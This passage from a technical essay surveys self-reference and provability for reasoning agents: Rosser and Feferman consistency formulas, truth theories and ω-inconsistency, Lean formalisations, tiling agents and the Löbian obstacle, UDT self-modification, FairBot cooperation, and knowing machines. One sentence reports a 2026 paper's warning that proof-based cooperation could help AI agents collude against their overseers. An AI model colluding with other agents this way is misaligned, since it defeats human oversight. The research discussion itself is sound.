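- If they do not know the game, but it is computable, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1. Here the players use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

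Both results assume that later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite, and that all players' beliefs are based on the same oracle. The results depend heavily on the second assumption, because the oracle selects one consistent set of mutual predictions in advance. When a game has several equilibria, this leaves unexplained how players arrive at the same one, which may be what one wanted to explain.

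The players in these theorems still treat their own strategies as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that predicts its whole universe, including its own actions. The agent starts by assigning some probability to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. A reflective oracle extends this range to universes in which such agents predict each other. The resulting predictor is a *reflective universal inductor*, whose beliefs contain a grain of truth about a universe that includes the predictor itself.

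Given a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's behaviour is then nearly a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because experience corrects an agent's beliefs only about the choices it actually makes.

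It can also lead to different behaviour. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as rational. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, each copy should defect. Their conclusion therefore depends on a disputed view of rational choice as well as on the oracle.

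### The four test statements as probabilities

With probabilities, the ignorance statement can say that each literal about the striped block has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The other statements also need new forms:

| Statement | Form with probabilities | Christiano and his co-authors | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Every literal about the striped block has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 | If there are finitely many literals, all strictly within these bounds, the robot is certain of it | If all prices stay clearly within the bounds, the robot learns this in the long run |
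| Consistency | No sentence and its negation both have a probability above 0.5 | Some assignments are certain of it | Prices become coherent in the limit, but may violate it on a given day |
| Soundness | What I am certain of is true | The robot is certain of each instance, although the one for β is false | The robot learns to trust its later prices |
| Knower sentence | I am less than 99 per cent sure of this sentence | Probability exactly 0.99 | Price approaches 99 cents |

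The post on inner reflection states without proof that a coherent assignment can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. The entry for consistency in the third column relies on this result. The result does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because no program can list all the sentences that a robot with such an assignment is certain of.

Reflective oracles cover less, because each query concerns one program. The robot can ask whether its own program would output "the striped block is on the floor" with probability above 0.01, and can do this for every literal on a finite list, but it cannot ask about all sentences in one query.

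Treating a probability of 0.99 as good enough for knowledge causes a problem in planning, because A4 then fails. If φ and "if φ then ψ" both have probability 0.99, the probability of ψ may be as low as 0.98. After fifty such steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.49. A robot that plans with probabilities therefore has to calculate how likely the whole plan is to succeed, not just check each fact against a threshold.

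## Checking that an encoding is consistent and says what was meant

After choosing a framework, such as levels, gaps or probabilities, a designer still has to write particular formulas and axioms, and can easily make mistakes. A formula can look right but mean something else, and a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The designer should check the meaning first, because a proof about the wrong formula is useless.

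### Consistency formulas that PA can prove

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). But it does prove some formulas that look like consistency statements. One of them comes from J. Barkley Rosser, who altered the notion of proof in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. Call φ *Rosser-provable* if

some number codes a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ.

If PA is consistent, the second condition never excludes anything, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. A designer might therefore write the consistency statement as "0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable". PA can prove this statement. Let p be the code of a proof of ¬(0 = 1). A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above p would not count, because p codes a proof of the negation. That leaves the finitely many codes below p, and PA can check that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

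A proof that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable gives no evidence that PA is consistent, because the claim could be true even if PA were inconsistent. Suppose PA proved 0 = 1, but every such proof had a larger code than the short proof of ¬(0 = 1). Then 0 = 1 would still not be Rosser-provable.

Gödel's theorem is unaffected because its proof needs the derivability conditions D1 to D3, and Rosser provability cannot satisfy all of them. D2, for example, is no longer obvious, because the proof of ψ obtained by modus ponens might have a larger code than some proof of ¬ψ, and ruling that out seems to require the consistency of PA. Rosser's formula is provable because whenever the theory refutes φ, it also proves that φ is not provable in Rosser's sense (Saitou and Noguchi 2026, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*).

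In 1960 Solomon Feferman kept the ordinary notion of proof but altered the list of axioms. He numbered the axioms of PA and put the nth on the list only if the first n axioms are consistent. If PA is consistent, the list contains every axiom of PA. PA can also prove, for each particular axiom, that it is on the list, because PA proves the consistency of any particular finite set of its axioms.

PA also proves that the listed axioms are consistent. A derivation of 0 = 1 would use finitely many of them, but the last of these is listed only if it is consistent with all the earlier axioms. Here D1 and D2 hold but D3 fails. D3 depends on describing proofs in a way that a program can check, whereas Feferman's condition on axioms concerns infinitely many possible derivations.

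Checking D1 to D3 reveals the problem with either formula. Testing on examples would not, since both formulas pick out exactly the right sentences if PA is consistent. However, D1 to D3 do not rule out formulas that are too strong. The description of PA's axioms that adds 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false satisfies all three, so the designer also has to read the definition.

### When a sentence refers to itself

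The knower sentence raises a similar question, because the diagonal lemma gives only an equivalence. PA proves that 0 = 0 is equivalent to "0 = 0 is provable", since it proves both, but 0 = 0 is not about its own provability. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser trace the behaviour of supposedly self-referential sentences to the choice of coding, the choice of formula to express the property, and the choice of method for obtaining the fixed point.

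*Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) builds on this work, starting from the *Kreisel–Henkin criterion*. Under this criterion, a sentence ascribes to itself the property expressed by φ(x) if it has the form φ(t) and the theory proves that the term t denotes the code of φ(t). The equation 0 = 0 does not meet this criterion for provability.

Meeting the criterion is not always enough, as Georg Kreisel showed in his reply to Henkin's question about the sentence "this sentence is provable". In a simpler version due to Henkin, one chooses a term t that names the sentence

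t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t),

and defines Prov′(x) as x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x). The new formula still picks out the provable sentences, because it excludes only the sentence that t names, which PA refutes. But Prov′(t) is that very sentence. By the criterion it ascribes provability to itself, and yet PA refutes it. Löb's theorem does not apply, because Prov′ violates D2.

Grabmayr and colleagues call this fixed point accidental because the definition of Prov′ already contains t. If Prov satisfies D1 to D3, applying the usual construction to Prov′ produces a different term and a provable sentence. Their paper proposes constraints on the coding and the construction that exclude the refutable sentences. A designer working with ordinary provability can ignore the distinction, since every sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to Con(PA). With Rosser's version of provability, different fixed points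 may behave differently.

The criterion does not cover the ignorance statement, which applies to itself through a variable. *Self-Reference Upfront* distinguishes self-reference "by mention" from self-reference by quantification and deals only with the first. Grabmayr and colleagues also exclude self-reference by quantification, because including it would presumably make "everything is identical to itself" count as self-referential. A designer can't ignore this second kind, because it produced the eight-line contradiction. Bolander's dependency graphs cover both kinds.

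### Two ways to prove consistency

Axioms that look harmless separately can be inconsistent together. Consider these two, for every sentence A:

T⌜¬A⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜A⌝

T⌜T⌜A⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜A⌝

Let l be a term that names the sentence ¬T(l), so that this sentence is a liar. Then

T(l) ↔ T⌜¬T(l)⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜T(l)⌝ ↔ ¬T(l).

The first step uses what l names, and the other two use the axioms in order. Testing a new set of axioms with the liar, the knower sentence and Curry's sentence is a quick way to find such contradictions, but finding none does not prove that the axioms are consistent.

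One way to prove consistency is to build a model, a structure in which every axiom is true. Since the rules of inference preserve truth, every theorem is also true in the model, so 0 = 1, which is false there, can't be a theorem. Kripke's fixed points and Bolander's truth assignments work this way. The proof assumes the structure exists, so it depends on the theory used to describe the structure, usually set theory.

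The other way is to translate the new theory into one we already trust. We replace the new predicate with a formula of the trusted theory so that every axiom becomes a theorem. Any proof of 0 = 1 in the new theory then becomes a proof of 0 = 1 in the trusted one.

Leaving the blocks aside, the introspection principles A1 and A3 to A6 are consistent if PA is. To show this, we replace K(x) with "Q proves x", making the same replacement inside the sentence that x names. PA proves the translations of A3, A4 and A6, which are versions of D1 to D3 for Q. PA also proves "if Q proves φ, then φ" for each φ, because Q has only finitely many axioms. This gives A1, and A5 follows from it. The translation does not work for A2, which would require Q to prove its own soundness.

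This translation assumes only that PA is consistent, and a program could carry it out on any given proof. It also leaves arithmetical sentences unchanged, so the new theory proves none that PA does not. A model requires stronger assumptions but gives the new predicate an interpretation. If the numbers in the model are just 0, 1, 2 and so on, the model also shows that the theory proves nothing false about them.

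A translation can be much harder to find. In 1981 Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan used models to show that the six truth axioms of CT, without the extended induction, prove no new arithmetic. They could not add a truth predicate to an arbitrary model of PA, because Lachlan had shown that some models do not allow one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors claimed that an elementary proof also existed, but nobody supplied one until 2015. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) showed that a program can convert proofs of arithmetic statements that use the truth axioms into PA proofs in polynomial time.

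### Consistent theories with false theorems

Vann McGee showed in 1992 that it is unsafe to keep as much of the truth schema as possible by adding any instance that does not cause a contradiction. For any sentence θ of arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ equivalent to T⌜δ⌝ ↔ θ. The instance T⌜δ⌝ ↔ δ then makes δ equivalent to δ ↔ θ, which implies θ. If θ is ¬Con(PA), this instance is consistent with PA, but together they prove that PA is inconsistent.

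The resulting theory is also *ω-inconsistent*. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but for each number 0, 1, 2, and so on, it also proves that this number does not. No ordinary contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these cases.

McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) proves that some much more natural theories of truth are ω-inconsistent too. The best known is *FS*, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. Of the two inconsistent axioms above, KF keeps the one that lets "true" repeat, while FS keeps the one for negation. FS adds to PA CT's axioms for "not", "and", "or" and the quantifiers, extended to sentences that contain T. It also adds two rules: from φ infer T⌜φ⌝, and from T⌜φ⌝ infer φ. FS therefore proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true, and it keeps classical logic throughout.

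McGee's sentence γ concerns an infinite sequence. Let γ₀ be γ itself, γ₁ the sentence "γ is true", γ₂ the sentence "'γ is true' is true", and so on. Let E be "every γₙ is true", and let γ be equivalent to ¬E. In words, γ is the claim that if one keeps putting "it is true that" in front of this sentence, one eventually gets something untrue. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short proof, which runs as follows in FS:

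1. γ ↔ ¬E. Diagonal lemma.
2. T⌜γ⌝ ↔ T⌜¬E⌝. From 1, by the first rule and the axioms.
3. T⌜γ⌝ → ¬T⌜E⌝. From 2 by the negation axiom.
4. E → T⌜E⌝. If every γₙ is true, then γ₁, γ₂ and all the later ones are. These state that γ₀ is true, that γ₁ is true, and so on, so the axiom for "every" makes E true as well.
5. E → T⌜γ⌝. Because γ is γ₀.
6. ¬E. By 3, 4 and 5, E would imply both T⌜E⌝ and its negation.
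7. γ. From 1 and 6.

Applying the first rule repeatedly to line 7 proves that γ₀ is true, γ₁ is true, and so on. But by line 6, some γₙ is not true. Dropping the second rule would not help, since the proof does not use it. *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) states the result for the axioms with the first rule alone.

Recalculating the truth predicate in stages shows how FS can still be consistent. At the first stage, T holds of an arbitrary set of sentences. At each later stage, T holds of the sentences that were true at the stage before. Every theorem of FS is true from some stage onwards, because each use of the first rule requires only one more stage. Since 0 = 1 is true at no stage, FS does not prove it. Each γₙ also becomes true at some stage and stays true, but they are never all true at the same stage.

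The numbers are the ordinary ones at every stage, so all the arithmetical theorems of FS are correct. An ω-inconsistent theory therefore need not prove false arithmetic, although FS does prove something false about the sequence of γs. A robot that used FS to look for the untrue γₙ would search forever. *Development Processes* (2025) calls ω-inconsistency the main philosophical drawback of FS, but argues that one can accept the theory by treating truth as something that changes from stage to stage. This explains the result, but the robot's search would still never end.

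Stern relates McGee's theorem to Löb's. Suppose a theory like FS could infer that every number has a given property after proving it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then "every γₙ is true", read as a property of the sentence that starts the sequence, would satisfy D1 to D3. But the negation axiom implies that 0 = 1 lacks this property, which amounts to a consistency statement of the kind that Gödel's second theorem rules out.

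Fjellstad's *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models* shows that a truth theory whose valid inferences do not always chain together is also ω-inconsistent, so restricting how inferences combine does not avoid the problem either. The infinitesimal error in Christiano and his co-authors' probabilities is a related defect.

A designer can rule out ω-inconsistency by building a model whose numbers are only 0, 1, 2 and so on. KF has such a model because Kripke's construction adds a truth predicate to ordinary arithmetic.

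### How much the theory can still prove

A theory may pass all these checks because it proves very little. The truth schema for sentences without T is one example. Logicians compare the strength of theories of truth by finding how many of Tarski's levels, each with axioms like those of CT, would prove the same sentences of arithmetic as a given theory does.

| Theory | Tarskian levels that it matches |
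|---|---|
| Truth schema for sentences without T | None, since it adds no arithmetic to PA |
| CT | One |
| FS | All the finite levels |
| PKF | All levels below ω^ω |
| KF | All levels below ε₀ |
| Feferman's extension of KF | All levels below Γ₀ |
| VF | More than any of the above |

The ordinal ε₀ is the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Γ₀ is much larger, and logicians often treat it as the limit of what one can justify by building levels step by step.

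CT is enough to prove that PA is sound. FS can replace any finite number of levels in a hierarchy of truth predicates, but not the transfinite levels above them. KF can replace many of those transfinite levels with a single truth predicate, even though it allows a sentence and its negation both to lack truth. FS keeps the negation axiom, which gives it a more familiar notion of truth but makes it a weaker theory.

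PKF and KF describe the same fixed points, but PKF proves less, even about ordinary numbers. So weakening the logic for sentences that contain T also removes some theorems that don't contain T. The loss is even greater if KF and its base theory both lack the law that φ or ¬φ always holds, because KF then proves no arithmetical theorems beyond those of the base theory.

Andrea Cantini's VF treats gaps differently, with every classical tautology counted as true. For example, the disjunction of the liar sentence and its negation is true in VF, although neither part is. VF therefore cannot include the axiom that a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is.

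The table ranks theories only by their arithmetic, which may not be what a designer needs. For the robot to ask about the striped block, its theory has to derive particular consequences from the ignorance statement, and a theory higher in the table may not derive them.

### Checking the proofs by machine

Proofs about codes are long, and it is easy to skip a step. Natarajan Shankar began the work of checking Gödel's theorems by computer in 1986. Lawrence Paulson later proved both theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. He used a theory of *hereditarily finite sets* instead of arithmetic. These are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. They can represent formulas and proofs more directly than products of primes. Russell O'Connor had worked with arithmetic, but according to Saitou and Noguchi he assumed several of the facts needed for the second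 theorem.

Saitou and Noguchi report a Lean proof of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic, and they know of no earlier one. They finished it on 4 September 2024, without using the placeholders Lean accepts for missing proofs. Their proof of the first theorem covers extensions of a theory even weaker than Q, and their proof of the second covers theories with much less induction than PA. On 6 April 2025 they also finished a proof of Solovay's theorem that GL captures the general laws of provability.

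A direct proof of the second incompleteness theorem would have required reasoning in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid much of this by showing that a sentence is true in every model of the theory, which implies, by the completeness theorem, that the theory proves it. They also prove the incompleteness theorems for any formula that satisfies the relevant derivability conditions, and show separately that the standard provability formula satisfies them.

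Lean checks that the proof establishes the stated theorem, but it cannot check that the formula for consistency means what the designer intended. It would also accept a correct proof that PA proves Rosser's consistency formula. Anyone who relies on a machine-checked theorem of this kind therefore has to read the definitions, though not the proof.

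## Agents that rely on their own later reasoning

An agent that keeps working will later act on proofs it has not yet found, so it needs the soundness statement to make decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked whether an agent can approve a successor that reasons the same way it does. If it can, the agent's design *tiles*, meaning that it can repeat through any number of generations.

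### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the robot performs an action only if its theory T proves that the action is safe, meaning that no tower falls. One possible action is to hand over to a new robot that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The robot can't check all of the new robot's actions in advance, because they will depend on blocks that have not arrived yet. It therefore needs a general argument:

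1. The new robot performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Whatever the new robot does is safe.

Line 1 follows from the new robot's program. Line 2 is the soundness statement for T, applied to claims about safety. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only for actions that it already proves safe, so the robot would have to find every proof its successor will need before it could hand over control. The robot faces the same problem if it leaves itself running until tomorrow.

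The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose a progression of theories starts with PA as T₀ and adds uniform reflection at each stage. A robot that uses T₅ can prove line 2 for T₄, so it can hand over to a robot that uses T₄, which can hand over to one that uses T₃, and so on until the handovers stop at T₀. Starting at a transfinite level only postpones the end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A robot at level ω, for instance, has to choose a finite level for its successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, whereas a designer would normally want successors to improve.

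### Safe for an unspecified number of steps

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids the descent by weakening what the robot has to prove. Its theory has a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Besides the axioms of PA, it has for every formula φ(x) the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in this same theory. A proof that something holds for κ thus guarantees only that it holds for κ − 1.

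The robot's goal is now that no tower falls during the next κ steps. Suppose the handover takes one step and is safe. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom turns each proof that the new robot acts on into a guarantee for the κ − 1 steps after the handover. Together with the handover step, this covers all κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to guarantee. The robot can therefore approve the new robot, which can approve another robot with the same theory.

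The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true. If κ is 1, the new axioms state that the theorems hold when κ is 0, which was just shown, and the same argument applies to each larger number in turn. An onlooker can therefore conclude that the towers will stand for any number of steps, but the robots cannot. As a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains, they consider it possible that they become inconsistent after step κ, but this does not matter to them because their goal extends only to step κ. The drawback is that every goal must have this form. "No tower falls" fits it well, but "sooner or later, build a tower" does not, because no number of steps without a tower violates that goal.

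### Accepting successors that are provably good

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a toy problem in which a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept many different successors, as long as every chain of successors keeps taking the chocolate.

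Call a program *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. The natural rule is to accept Y if T proves that Y is good. A program with this rule does not accept itself. To do so, T would have to prove that, for every Y,

□good(Y) → good(Y).

If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, good(Y) is false, so T would have to prove that it does not prove good(Y). T would then prove its own consistency.

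Payor changes the definition. A program X is now *good\** if it takes the chocolate and if, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good\*. The new rule is to accept Y if T proves that Y is good\*. For a program with this rule to be good\*, it has to take the chocolate, which it does, and the following has to hold for every Y:

□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y).

This is a tautology, so T proves that the program is good\*, and the program accepts itself. The old definition required accepted successors to be good, while the new one requires only that T proves them good\*. According to Payor, the old rule requires a single proof, found in advance, that all later proofs, however long, are trustworthy, while the new rule requires only the assurance that a proof will exist whenever a successor appears.

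The definition of good\* refers to itself, but only inside □. A reader objected that such an equation could have many solutions, so the program might trust copies of itself but not programs based on another solution. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

The new program accepts everything the old one accepts, as well as the old program itself. But T still cannot prove that the new program is good in the original sense, because this would again imply that T is consistent. An onlooker has to assume that T is sound at each link to conclude that all ten programs in a chain take the chocolate. The robot can therefore hand over again, but it still has no proof that the handover is safe.

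The rule also rejects some harmless successors. Consider a program that accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good\*. If T is sound, this program is just as safe, but Payor's program rejects it because T cannot in general prove that □□good\*(Y) implies □good\*(Y). The limitation is clearer in a rule from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, where X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X also accepts. With PA as T, this amounts to Payor's rule, since the programs X accepts are exactly those that T proves good\*. Successors can therefore be more selective than the first program, but not less selective.

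### From proof to expected utility

A reader of Payor's post suggested requiring high probability instead of certainty. If the chance of failure is at most 0.5 per cent at the first handover, and this limit halves at each later one, the chain has at least a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. Payor replied that one would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) moves further away from proof. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent does not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. The agent compares expected utilities and does not have to prove that its later decisions are safe. The paper starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

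Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, an agent that has seen heads refuses, since paying can only lose it money. Before the toss, however, willingness to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse has a reason to modify itself to pay. An updateless agent has no such reason, since it already pays.

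One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole *policy* at once, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. They prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because another policy can always produce the same behaviour without it. The robot can pretend to rewire itself and later choose whatever the new wiring would have forced it to do.

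Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no decision has to rely on a later one. It conflicts with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean Principle*, the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose choices it cannot yet predict.

The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button on two occasions and cannot remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected value. It would then gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1.

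The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore adds an assumption that excludes such cases. If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

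In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Each self-modification may change only one other choice and may not force further self-modifications. Suppose the robot considers rewiring itself today so that it presses green tomorrow. Rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire itself today and pressing green tomorrow anyway. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action today and any action tomorrow. If the robot expects its decision rule to find tomorrow's action in the best pair, rewiring has no advantage.

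The robot does not need to know what it will do tomorrow, only that it will follow UDT 1.0. But the proof also assumes that the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own is part of the best pair of actions. It needs a further assumption, called *Faith in Joint Argmax*, which allows the robot to be unsure which action its rule will produce but requires it not to underestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. The robot also needs expectations about its own expectations, and they suggest using the probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors for these.

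An appendix proves a variant that assumes knowing one choice never changes the best choice on another occasion. This excludes the button game whatever the agent expects, because the best button to press is the one it presses the other time. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead allows Faith in Joint Argmax to be wrong by a small amount ε. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so no self-modification looks better by more than ε. Learning would have to reduce ε to zero for the problem to disappear.

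Demski and colleagues hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but logical induction is hard to combine with updatelessness. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, so one based on a logical inductor would keep acting on the arbitrary probabilities the inductor assigned at the start. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent is stable, not that it is safe, since an agent that wants towers to fall also has no reason to change itself.

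### Programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two programs play once, after reading each other's code. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

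Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Mihály Bárász and others proved, even though they seem to face an endless regress in which each waits for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why they cooperate. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can establish from the code that if φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate. Hence PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. If PA proves only truths about such programs, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

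The FairBots need □φ → φ for only one sentence, which their programs make true once a proof of it exists, whereas the robot at the handover needed it for every claim about safety, including false ones.

A real program cannot search forever, so Andrew Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k symbols and proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Two copies of the limited program cooperate if k is large enough. Roughly, this works because writing down the number k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof of cooperation grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ must be than the proof of □φ → φ. Until someone finds an explicit bound, a designer does not know how large a search to allow.

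*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this bounded setting in Lean 4. Lean's kernel has checked each reported outcome, except where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length. In those cases, it has checked a theorem that states the dependence. The paper also solves an open problem about two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, with the same limit k. DupocBot, the bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

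Their solution uses a transposition argument, which can be put this way. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. If DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, exchanging the words throughout would give an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. If the proof system is sound, DupocBot would then defect, but finding the first proof makes it cooperate. DupocBot therefore finds no such proof and defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates and DupocBot exploits it.

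Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent instead of its code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They warn that the same mechanism could help AI agents collude against the people overseeing them.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Payor found it unsatisfying to explain a choice by Löb's theorem, partly because he is working on notions of proof for which the theorem fails. His alternative is to cooperate if one can prove that the others would cooperate if one did. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) bases group cooperation on a lemma of Payor's: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof is short:

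1. x → (□x → x). A tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). From 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x. The assumption.
4. □x → x. From 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). From 4 by D1.
6. x. From 3 and 5.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if T proves □x → x. Then if T proves □x → x, everyone cooperates, which is the assumption in line 3. By the lemma, T proves x. The proof needs neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

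### Machines that know their own code

Every agent in this section can read its own program. Research on *knowing machines* shows that an agent's knowledge of its own program conflicts with knowledge of its own soundness. In this research, K is a knowledge operator added to the language of arithmetic, and a knower is a machine if some program lists exactly the sentences it knows.

William Reinhardt asked whether a knower that satisfies principles such as A1 to A4 could know that it is a machine. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent. The knower may know that some program lists everything it knows and that everything it knows is true, but it cannot know which program this is.

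To see why, let e be the machine's program. The diagonal lemma supplies an arithmetical sentence β that is equivalent to "e does not list β". If the machine knew that e is its own program, it could reason as follows:

1. If e lists β, then I know β. This follows from knowing that e is my program.
2. If I know β, then β is true. This is A2.
3. If e lists β, then e does not list β. From 1, 2 and the definition of β.
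4. So e does not list β, which means that β is true.

The machine now knows β, so e lists β, which makes β false. This contradicts A1. Carlson's machine never reaches line 1, because it knows only that some program lists everything it knows, and so has no particular e from which to build β.

Samuel Alexander's *A Machine That Knows Its Own Code* (2014) gives up line 2 instead. He constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is. Everything the machine knows is true, but it does not know this about itself. A designer who keeps A1 and drops A2 makes the same choice.

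The two machines fail to approve copies of themselves for different reasons. Carlson's machine knows that its own knowledge is true, but it cannot establish from the copy's code that the copy will rely only on what the original knows. Alexander's machine can establish this, but it cannot conclude that what the copy relies on is true.

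## How far the results apply to present AI systems

Carlson's and Alexander's machines know everything that follows from what they know. Language models, the systems that now most often describe themselves in words, lack this property, so many of the theorems do not apply to them directly.

### What the theorems assume

Gödel's second theorem applies to a theory that is consistent, has axioms a program can list, contains everything that follows from those axioms, and has a formula for its own provability that satisfies D1 to D3. Löb's theorem needs the same conditions except consistency. The table shows whether a language model and the theory behind a proof assistant such as Lean meet each condition.

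| Condition | Language model alone | Theory behind a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A program can list the axioms | The weights (the model's learned numbers) determine a program, but it has no axioms | Yes |
| Consistency | No, since different prompts can produce contradictory answers | Probably, though the theory cannot prove it |
| Closure under inference | No, since a model may accept A and "if A then B" but reject B | Yes |
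| Formula for its own provability | It can write "I cannot prove this", but no rule ties these words to its other answers | Yes |

Montague's and Thomason's theorems don't apply to the model either, because they need A3 and A4. Tarski's theorem is about languages, so it holds for the language of arithmetic whoever uses it.

A language model can state its own ignorance more easily than Peano arithmetic (PA) can. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so proving "I cannot prove φ" would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. A language model that contradicts itself does not go on to assert every sentence, so it can correctly say that it doesn't know where the striped block is, whether or not its other statements are consistent.

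One weaker result holds for any program M that answers questions about arithmetic. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence β that is equivalent to "M does not answer 'yes' to β", so M either affirms β when it is false or fails to affirm it when it is true. However, β has to contain a full description of M. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that a model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. β would therefore be too long for such a model to take as input.

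Suppose a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them. Unless the kernel has a bug, everything the pair certifies is a theorem of Lean's type theory. The incompleteness theorems apply to that theory whether a model or a person writes the proofs, so the pair cannot certify that the theory is consistent. Like PA, though, Lean's theory can prove a true claim about finitely many checkable cases. For example, if Lean never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 from this model when the prompt and reply are under a million words, the theory can prove that, although the proof would be far too long to write out.

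### A theorem that a system supposedly cannot formulate

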